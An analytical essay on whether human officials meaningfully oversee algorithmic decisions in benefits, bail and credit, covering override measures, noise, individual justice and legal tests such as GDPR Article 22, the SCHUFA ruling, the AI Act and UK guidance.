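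People may reject most wrong advice without being good at recognising it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. When people had initially disagreed with the advice, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Much of their resistance to wrong advice was therefore a general reluctance to change their answers, and they were only somewhat able to tell wrong advice from right.

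Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement that does not require people to recognise bad advice. A person and the AI decide each case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. For officials who are right 75% of the time and a tool that is right 80% of the time, the expected accuracy is

(0.75 × 0.80) + (0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75) = 0.8625.

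The first term covers cases where the official and the tool are both right. The others cover cases where only one is right and the second official sides with the correct answer. The office would get about 863 of every 1,000 cases right, nearly as many as Office B, but would need a second official in 350 of the 1,000. The arrangement should also help officials keep their skills, because they all decide without the tool.

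The calculation assumes that the officials and the tool make unrelated mistakes. But in the data, people tended to go wrong on the same cases as the AI, and the tie-breakers rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. The arrangement still beat ordinary AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues calculated this by combining answers that people had already given, so an office that adopted the arrangement might get different results.

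Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not distinguish good judgement from copying a good tool. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness as the override rate. About half recorded what people thought before seeing the advice, then measured how often those who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often those who started out right resisted wrong advice.

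When an official approves a correct recommendation, these measures can show whether she reached the same answer herself or copied it, which the override gap cannot. They require the agency to record her answer before showing her the output, which takes extra time. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so the studies offer little guidance on how trained officials would perform.

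### When there is no agreed right answer

To calculate the override gap, someone has to decide which outputs were wrong. For the sickness benefit, the agency could give a sample of claimants a full medical assessment and compare the results with the tool's recommendations. An official who overrode the tool's refusal of the warehouse worker would then be right if the assessment found that he qualified. If the agency instead wanted to support people who would still be out of work a year later, the same override could count as a mistake. Whoever chooses the standard is therefore making a policy judgement before anyone counts the overrides.

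The comparison of the three offices also counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose all the overrides in Office B turned awards into refusals, stopping 120 awards to people who did not qualify and refusing 40 people who did. The office's accuracy would still be 88% and its override gap 0.55. But if a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful award, the 40 refusals count as 160 against the 120 awards prevented, and the office does more harm than the tool would have done alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures of performance that account for how bad different errors are. Such measures would reveal this problem, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each error, and people who disagree about what the benefit is for may choose different weights.

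For the same reason, a low override gap does not prove that officials are careless. Like the Virginia judges who spared young defendants, they may disagree with the tool's purpose, and we would need to know their reasons to tell such disagreement from bad prediction.

Officials can also score well when nobody at the agency has chosen the standard. Those in Office B might be excellent at spotting claimants whom the tool has misjudged under a standard that came with the software. Their case judgement would affect many outcomes, but the vendor would still have made the policy judgement. Accuracy figures would not reveal this, so an assessor would have to ask who at the agency can change the standard and whether anyone there has considered a different one.

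## Arguments for and against keeping human judgement

A large override gap shows that officials can tell when a tool is wrong, but an agency still has to decide whether it wants them to step in. People working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two working alone, so an agency that cared only about accuracy would sometimes leave the decision to the tool. Fairness could support either choice, because the warehouse worker may be entitled to the same answer as anyone else with his injury, or to a decision by someone who has considered what is unusual about his case.

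### Treating like cases alike

The argument for replacing officials has three premises:

1. Different officials often decide the same case differently.
2. A public body should treat like cases alike.
3. An algorithm gives the same output for the same data, and an agency can test it on thousands of past cases before using it.

It follows that if an algorithm is at least as accurate as the officials, the agency should let it decide.

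There is good evidence that decisions depend on who makes them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. He reports that differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound them. One study he cites found that the differences doubled, and that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer.

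The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book on the subject with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, calls such unwanted variation noise. He distinguishes it from bias, which pushes judgements in the same direction. For judgements on a numerical scale,

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the distance between the average judgement and the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose a claimant should receive £100 a week, and three officials would award her £80, £100 and £120. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. A program that always awarded £90 would have a squared error of only 100. By this measure the program is better, although it never pays the right amount and one official in three does.

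The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from bail decisions in New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if judges released them. In one simulation, following its predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

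These figures are hard to verify because courts see outcomes only for the people they release. A judge may have jailed a defendant for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80. The algorithm can choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour is on record. Researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. This tests whether the algorithm is better at choosing whom else to jail. It provides much less evidence about people whom even lenient judges would have jailed, so the estimate of how many people the courts could safely release is less certain.

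Judges might also have aims that the algorithm does not account for, as the Virginia judges did with young defendants. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Rambachan later analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, which means choosing the option with the best average result when each possible result is weighted by its probability and importance. Different priorities are therefore unlikely to explain everything these judges did. The finding gives no reason to replace the other judges, whose decisions might reflect good judgement or mistakes that the method could not detect.

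The bail result also depends on the algorithm. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska cites a study in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Wisconsin's courts used. An agency therefore cannot assume that a product it buys will outperform its staff.

### The same mistake in every case

When an algorithm misreads a rule, the error affects every claimant, not just those handled by one official. CCC's workshop report says that errors that might once have been idiosyncratic become systematic. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) mentions families in Arkansas who lost disability benefits when a crude algorithm wrongly found them ineligible, and an automated system in the Netherlands that wrongly accused 20,000 families of benefits fraud.

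Defenders of automation can reply that a systematic mistake is easier to repair. An agency that finds its program paying everyone £90 instead of £100 can change one line of code, whereas it might have to retrain hundreds of officials to correct their separate habits. Huq similarly argues that reformers can reduce bias in a machine centrally. But someone has to look for the mistake and want to correct it. Australia's government used income averaging for years under Robodebt, despite having legal advice against it before the scheme began.

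Consistency also has little value if the criterion is bad. A program that refused every claimant born on a Tuesday would treat like cases alike by its own definition of "like", because the premise about equal treatment does not determine which similarities matter. Accuracy does not always settle the question either. As the CCC report points out, two algorithms with identical rates of false positives and false negatives can make their mistakes about very different people. Choosing between them requires a policy judgement.

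In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that even if people decide badly, it doesn't follow that machines would do better, because decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that the usual comparison between people and machines leaves out. Their objection is strongest where a good decision requires more than a correct prediction. It has little force against a program that adds up a claimant's earnings.

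### Facts that nobody foresaw

Suppose the warehouse worker can still lift boxes, but his painkillers make him drowsy and he works among forklift trucks. The benefit score has no field for this. An official who reads his letter can see why it matters, even if she has never had a similar case.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. This is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He starts from the fact that designers choose in advance which features a rule or model will use. Some cases contain a relevant fact that the designers left out. A just decision takes account of that fact, which requires recognising its importance without a precedent. If only people can do this, a person must be able to decide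 the case.

Huq doubts several of these steps. The law often deliberately limits which facts count. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour makes a driver's skill irrelevant, while an instruction to "drive reasonably" would not. Under a fixed rule, a new fact makes no difference, whether a person or an algorithm decides. Even a broad standard may turn into predictable sub-rules once officials have applied it thousands of times.

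Huq also denies that generalising about people is always wrong, since governments require seatbelts and vaccinations based on statistics about populations. An algorithm can use individual evidence too, and a human official may rely on stereotypes. But Huq does see a difference between statistical and individual evidence when the state punishes someone for a past act. He adapts an example about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees it as blue. If the screen is actually another colour, the owner made an unlucky guess, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight. Punishing people based on guesses like the owner's would not deter them, because the penalty would not depend on what they did.

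Binns's argument still holds after these objections, but in fewer cases. It applies when the law leaves the list of relevant facts open and a new fact can change the right answer. It covers the drowsy warehouse worker if the medical test is about his general ability to work safely, but not if parliament has limited the test to how many kilos he can lift.

It also matters whether officials would notice the fact. Przegalinska objects that critics compare AI with idealised human judgement. She cites research on how an organisation's routines can keep its staff from recognising that something is going wrong, including a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The welfare workers Lipsky described sorted people into types because they had no time for individual attention. An agency that gives its staff three minutes for each file isn't providing individual justice, so it cannot defend their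 role on that ground.

### A right to a person, or to a better machine

People may feel entitled to a human decision even when a human would not decide more accurately. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Huq looked for a general justification for such a right and found none.

He argues that a human decision may undermine a person's dignity rather than respect it. A claimant who has to describe her illness to a powerful stranger may feel humiliated, and the stranger may dislike her. An impersonal program spares her both. He also points out that public bodies often act without giving reasons, for example when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. In his view, people supplied the reasons for a machine's decision earlier, when they chose the data and the features. This assumes that they had reasons for those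 choices. If a threshold came with the software and nobody questioned it, the agency has no such reason for using it.

The case of Catherine Taylor, which the data scientist Cathy O'Neil publicized, is harder for Huq. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but he thinks it misleads people about the value of human review. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He expects that if refused applicants could appeal to a person, wealth, education and social class would influence who did. Some appeals without merit would succeed, and someone in greater need would lose the money. He would rather audit the whole system and improve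 its data.

The studies of probation officers are a poor guide to Taylor's case because they tested whether an officer could predict reoffending better than a formula. The official who helped Taylor only had to check whether a record was correct, which is often possible with a document or a phone call. An agency can also audit the system and still hear her appeal, which matters because a database improved a year later would not have housed her in time. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation.

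Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which requires predicted probabilities to match how often the predicted outcomes occur. This would protect the warehouse worker from a misleading score, but it would not determine where the agency should set the threshold.

Some later writers share Huq's doubts but still want to protect people's influence over decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that this right has failed to secure accuracy, dignity or its other aims, and calls for different legal mechanisms to support human agency. That failure is consistent with Green's objection that a person in the process often provides no real oversight.

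### Better decisions that nobody understands

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher is concerned with the legitimacy of government, meaning its right to exercise power over people. He defines "algocracy" as a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. A tax office that uses software to select returns for inspection is partly algocratic.

He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund developed about rule by experts:

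1. Public decisions can have better or worse outcomes, and better outcomes make the process that produces them more legitimate.
2. Some algorithms are better than people at finding those outcomes.
3. Therefore, giving these algorithms more authority makes government more legitimate.

Danaher thinks legitimacy also depends on how a government reaches its decisions, including whether people can understand them and take part. Nobody would accept torturing witnesses even if it produced accurate verdicts. An algorithm too complex for people to follow can improve outcomes while excluding everyone from the process. Danaher considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. Refusing to use such systems would sacrifice their benefits, and he doubts that attempts to accommodate them will work well enough.

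Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that an algorithm, unlike a human ruler, does not seem to be bound by such duties. The last point matters less for today's systems, because ICE and the National Endowment for the Humanities were still bound by their legal duties when they used software, and a court could hold the endowment to them.

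Danaher's worry also covers fewer systems than his term suggests. Anyone can understand a threshold of 60, or a rule that refuses a grant when bank deposits exceed R624. People were shut out of those decisions because nobody consulted them or because the rules excluded their evidence. Engstrom similarly argues that much of the automated state's opacity is legal and intentional, since American law has long shielded many enforcement decisions from review. A simpler model would not remove that opacity.

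### Stating reasons and responding to them

Unlike older scoring tools, a language model can read a letter about drowsiness and forklifts and write a paragraph explaining why the letter does or does not change the result. This weakens the claim that a machine considers only features its designers listed in advance.

Nevada planned to use such a tool for disputes over unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim, and supply its own analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. The stated aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the tool, the agency would investigate the discrepancy, so referees might have the same incentive to agree as the ICE officers who had to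 explain their objections.

A referee who signs after five minutes issues reasons that she did not use to reach the decision. These reasons do not show that anybody weighed the claimant's evidence, though they may be good and the claimant may learn more from them than from a standard letter. ChatGPT also gave a reason for each of its answers about humanities grants, and these reasons helped end funding for a whaling museum's pavilion.

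A decision-maker who mentions a doctor's certificate is responding to it only if a relevant change in the certificate could change the decision. To test a model, an assessor could take a real file, alter the certificate so that the claimant can lift 20 kilos instead of 5, and run the model again. She could also polish the English in the claimant's letter without changing the facts. A model that ignored the first change or reacted to the second would be responding to the wrong things, however sensible its explanations sounded. Officials, who also sometimes decide first and find their reasons afterwards, can be tested the same way.

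A model could pass this test, which would show that machines can respond to evidence, but it would still be applying a criterion that someone else had set. The warehouse worker may accept the facts in his file but object that the criterion is unsuitable for people on strong medication. If he persuades an official, she can use her discretion or press her agency to change the criterion, and her superiors can hold her to account for what she does. A model can recommend this change, but someone with authority has to take it up. A language model may also answer the same question differently on another day, and the agency then loses some of the consistency that was the main argument for automation.

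### Automating the cases and debating the rule

A middle position is to let machines decide individual cases while people with authority deliberate on the rule and remain responsible for it, as under the Dutch speeding law. Part of the legal process for this already exists in the United States, where agencies are required to consult the public on new policies. Engstrom notes that many proposals to "democratise AI" are vaguer versions of this requirement.

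Boston's public schools are an example of what can go wrong when the debate comes too late. The school system held a competition for an algorithm to plan bus routes and school start times. Masuga reports in *Toward a Critical Analysis Framework of Digital Algorithms for Policy Makers* that the recommended timetable would have saved an estimated $5 million, but parents protested because some schools would start as early as 7:15 a.m. An official reviewing each school separately could not have settled the dispute, which was about how to weigh family life against savings. Parents might not have objected to the goal of "efficient transport" in the abstract, so a useful consultation has to show people how a rule would affect them, for example by running it on last year's cases before adopting it.

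The position suits decisions where the law can list the relevant facts in advance, reliable records establish them, and the agency can easily undo a mistake. Huq adds that machine learning needs many similar cases and plenty of past data, and that most current tools find correlations, so they are not designed to answer questions about causes or values.

A parking fine meets these conditions. A camera records that a car stayed until 12:15 when its driver had paid until noon. The record is evidence about that car, like the friend's view of the laptop, and not a guess based on how similar drivers behave. Checking every fine by hand would be wasteful. If each check cost £30 and one £60 fine in 100 were wrong, the council would spend £3,000 to save one driver £60. It should still let drivers appeal to a person, because a driver may have collapsed in the street or found the payment machine broken.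 Few drivers will appeal, so this will cost much less than checking every fine, though Huq's warning about who appeals applies here too.

A disability claim meets the conditions only in part. A program can check the claimant's age and contributions against records, and a published rule can set the payment. Ability to work is harder to reduce to a list, since pain varies from day to day and the important fact may be in a letter. Huq includes welfare decisions among those that machines could plausibly make, but the Arkansas families show how much a wrong refusal can harm people before anyone corrects it. An agency could automate the record checks and the clearest awards, and have an official examine the medical evidence before any refusal. Wrongful awards would then be more likely to go unnoticed than wrongful refusals, so someone with authority should decide openly that the agency prefers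 that mistake. Officials would also reach different decisions on similar claims, and the agency would have to measure how much they differ by giving several of them the same file.

Removing a child from home fails nearly all the conditions. A score that predicts removals, like Colorado's, may help a team decide which reports to investigate. But a court deciding on removal has to ask whether this child would be better off elsewhere, or at home with more support. That question is about causes and values, and the court cannot answer it from past removals. The parents may also have changed in ways that their records do not show. Huq cites public concern that risk scores for child abuse do not account for a person's efforts to improve their life. Correcting a wrong decision later cannot restore the years a family spent apart, or undo the harm to a child left in danger.

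Deliberating over a general rule cannot replace judgement in such a case, because any rule broad enough to cover it, such as "act in the child's best interests", does not settle what to do. Noise is still a serious problem, since a family's future should not depend on which judge is sitting that day. Courts and agencies can reduce it by having several people assess the evidence independently before discussing it, which keeps the decision with people who can hear the parents' answer.

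## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

An official signed the warehouse worker's refusal, but a court might still find that the program made the decision. That finding can determine whether the worker is entitled to an explanation, a chance to respond and a review by a person. Most of the legal tests depend on how much a person contributed to a decision, but an American doctrine depends on whether an agency has in effect made a rule that applies to every case.

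### The EU's ban on fully automated decisions

In January 1978, France barred its courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive generalised the idea, and it later became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. The limits are tighter for health data, which matters for sickness benefits.

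EU data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if an official signs whatever the program proposes. The advice did not settle what happens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

That question reached the EU's Court of Justice through the case of a woman identified as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against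 SCHUFA, so she went to court.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not give her one either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

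The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful, since one of the exceptions might apply. The German court had serious doubts about the most obvious exception, because the German statute regulated how companies use a score, not how they create it. In another case, in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that claims a trade secret must now submit the claim to an authority or a court instead of simply refusing to answer.

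The SCHUFA test is hard to apply in advance. Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score may count as a decision at one bank but not at another. One bank may refuse everyone below a cut-off, while another weighs the score against salary and savings. SCHUFA has to inform people about automated decisions before it can know how each buyer will use the score.

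The evidence the judges relied on is also ambiguous, as acceptance rates usually are. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score automatically, or its loan officers may study each file and worry about the same debts that lowered the score. To tell which is happening, a court would need to see what the bank does when a file contradicts the score.

Article 22 is easiest to enforce when nobody looked at the case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. These drivers lost their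 income from Uber while they were blocked.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, the company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber ended the disputed practices in 2021 and 2022 and now has people review suspensions. The dispute over permanent deactivations depends on whether a person examined those accounts before Uber closed them, so the company's internal records may be decisive.

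The EU had not amended Article 22 by late October 2026, although a wider reform of the GDPR is under way. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change that reading, so the reform could alter who has to act.

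### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of a system, so a company may have to meet its requirements before the system has decided anything. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

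The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

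A provider would show compliance mainly through the system's design, instructions and technical documents. These can prove that an official was able to reject a recommendation, but not that she considered doing so. ICE's detention program let officers override its recommendations to detain someone, but they almost never did.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This reduces the risk that one tired reviewer will accept a false match, though both reviewers may make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

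These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A benefit score belongs to the first group, so its provider has until December 2027 to comply.

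### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make significant decisions this way in most circumstances if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

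The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
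- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. Checking a sample is not enough, because nobody has reviewed the remaining decisions. The system's designers do not count as reviewers, since they finished their work before the case arose. The ICO also wants organisations to record how a person was involved.

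In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and the human resources manager looks at the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful because the manager makes that decision. It would not be meaningful if the system issued the warning and the manager only read a monthly summary.

The ICO's draft covers the reviewer in more detail than the SCHUFA ruling does, but most of its factors concern the reviewer's opportunity to intervene. An agency could document its officials' training, authority and access to the file even if they overrode 2% of outputs at random. Only the first factor concerns the effect of their review. The ICO does not explain how to measure that effect, and a count of overrides cannot measure it.

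The ICO also says that a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts. South Africa's grant agency could argue that its bank check applied such a rule, because it compared deposits with a published limit. The ICO might reply that treating a gift from a sister as income requires evaluating personal information. If the agency's argument succeeded, safeguards that apply to sophisticated tools could fail to cover crude ones.

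The consultation on the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in the summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

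The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a parallel version of the test for police and other law enforcement bodies. It lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far a decision depended on profiling.

The ICO spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that employers often did not realise this or know which safeguards they needed. The ICO spoke to only a selection of employers, so its finding does not show how common the problem is. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO now expects recruiters to test regularly for bias and tell candidates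 how to request a human review.

### When software binds an agency

In the United States, someone could challenge the same software as a rule that binds officials in practice but was adopted without consulting the public. If the benefit score belonged to a federal agency, a challenger would try to show that officials were no longer free to award the benefit to people who scored below 60. An instruction to follow the score would be good evidence, as would a screen that blocked awards or a sharp fall in awards on the day the software changed.

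An agency could reply that officials still decide each claim individually and that courts have long let agencies develop policy case by case. Talbert answers that this flexibility is easiest to defend when officials keep real discretion, but that software can constrain their decisions before anyone opens a file.

He would require consultation when a system meets three conditions: officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or another legally protected interest; it limits reasoning the law would otherwise allow; and those limits shape the record that courts review. These conditions are his proposal, not an established legal test.

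The disability software eCAT is mandatory and shapes the official record, but it may have blocked only reasoning that the regulation already ruled out. ICE changed its detention program so that it no longer recommended releasing people, but officers could still release them, so Talbert is wrong to say that ICE eliminated an outcome option. The program therefore shows that software can influence officials heavily without removing any of their legal choices.

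The benefit score might not meet Talbert's conditions for the same reason. If officials can type any reason for an override, the software does not rule out any line of reasoning, even if they never use the option. The score could then be de facto policy without requiring consultation.

A successful challenge would restore policy judgement, because the agency would have to propose its threshold publicly and consider objections. But the agency could then lawfully adopt the same threshold and still leave officials no room for case judgement. This rulemaking doctrine also does not apply to private companies, so it would not help someone a bank or employer had rejected.

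### When a tool replaces a human decision

New York City and California regulate private companies' use of automated tools, but they define those tools differently. New York's Local Law 144 covers tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers must have such tools audited for bias.

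Suppose an employer gives a computer score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 35% and references 25%. The tool that produces the score is covered, even if a manager makes the final choice. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the tool is no longer covered unless the employer uses it to overrule other conclusions. The swap may barely affect who gets hired. Many employers never write down how much weight they give each criterion, so an inspector may have to rely on the employer's account.

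Rules from California's privacy regulator cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Rijo reports that the rules received final approval in September 2025 and that the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027.

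An employer that gives its tool's score 60% of the weight would therefore be covered in New York. Under California's definition, the employer could avoid the rules by having a qualified recruiter examine each application properly. New York's approach better covers tools that strongly influence a conscientious reviewer. California's gives the employer a reason to appoint a competent reviewer, but someone then has to check that the review is real.

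### One refusal, different answers

In a hypothetical case, officials have to use the benefit score, which an outside vendor calculates. The official handling the warehouse worker's claim has the training and authority to override the score, and she can type any reason. She spends two minutes on his file. Her office refuses 98 in 100 claimants who score below 60. New York's and California's rules do not cover public benefits, but their definitions show how the approaches differ.

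| Test | Likely result | Fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | The score is itself an automated decision | The office refuses nearly everyone with a low score |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The system meets the requirement to allow overrides | The official can reject the output |
| ICO's draft guidance | Uncertain | Whether she weighed the evidence in this case |
| Talbert's conditions | No public consultation needed | The software leaves all her reasoning open |
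| New York's definition | Covered | The score probably outweighs every other criterion |
| California's definition | Uncertain | Whether she analysed the score and the other evidence |

The British and Californian results depend on what she did in those two minutes, and the agency's records may show only that she opened the file and signed the refusal. She might have read the doctor's certificate and found it unconvincing, or she might never have scrolled down to it. The agency would have better evidence if it recorded her own view before showing her the score.

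### Green's objection to human oversight

Green concludes that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, which counts against most of these tests. The policies he reviewed all rely on people catching those mistakes, whether they restrict fully automated decisions, require officials to have the discretion to override the algorithm, or call for meaningful human input.

He thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency may know that a tool makes serious errors but adopt it anyway because the law allows it if a person reviews the results. The reviewer misses most of the errors, but the agency can still tell the public that a human made every decision. When a bad decision comes to light, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the agency can blame the official who approved it.

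In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using the score from COMPAS, a sentencing tool, so long as it did not determine the sentence, and required a written warning about its limitations. The court relied on human oversight, placing much of the responsibility on individual judges, although nobody had established how the tool used gender.

Green would put more of the responsibility on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. A benefits agency, for example, would have to run a trial showing that officials catch wrongful refusals, rather than simply promise that they would check them.

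One reply is that some review is better than none. Catherine Taylor might not have got her housing assistance if an official had not questioned her background check. In Dane County, the judge made fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone. If review had to wait for proof that reviewers are reliable, people could be harmed by errors that even an unreliable reviewer might have caught.

The reply is persuasive if the agency will use the tool anyway. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 100 claimants, and reviewers reverse 20 of those refusals without adding mistakes of their own. The review makes those 20 people better off. But suppose that officials working without the tool would have wrongly refused only 60 people, and that the agency adopted it because the promise of human review satisfied the law. Even with review, 80 people are now wrongly refused, so that promise has contributed to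 20 more wrongful refusals. Green's objection is therefore stronger when an agency is deciding whether to adopt a tool than when the tool is already in place and the only choice is whether to check it.

Under UK law, a claimant loses the special rights that come with an automated decision if an official's involvement counts as meaningful, though the claimant may still have an ordinary appeal. A legislature could prevent this loss by guaranteeing an explanation and a chance to contest the decision whether or not a person was involved. Agencies would then have less to gain from appointing a reviewer who does nothing.

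Green's own proposal would be slow and expensive, particularly for a small agency. The child protection trial in Colorado lasted more than a year and produced only borderline evidence of less harm to children. A vendor might update its model several times in that period, and the agency would have to decide which changes were large enough to require another trial.

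## What fairness certificates measure now

The evidence for a fairness certificate is usually easier to produce than the trials Green wants. An assessor compares the tool's outputs or errors across groups, such as men and women, and checks whether the differences are small enough. The calculation rarely includes what officials then do with the outputs.

### How an assessor issues a certificate

Existing and proposed schemes differ in detail but follow similar steps. The tool's developer, or the body that wants to use the tool, submits it to an assessor. Somebody decides which characteristics to examine, usually ones that discrimination law protects, and which groups to compare. Somebody also chooses the fairness metrics, the test data and the largest difference to tolerate between groups. The assessor runs the tool, calculates the metrics and signs the certificate if the results fall within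 the limits.

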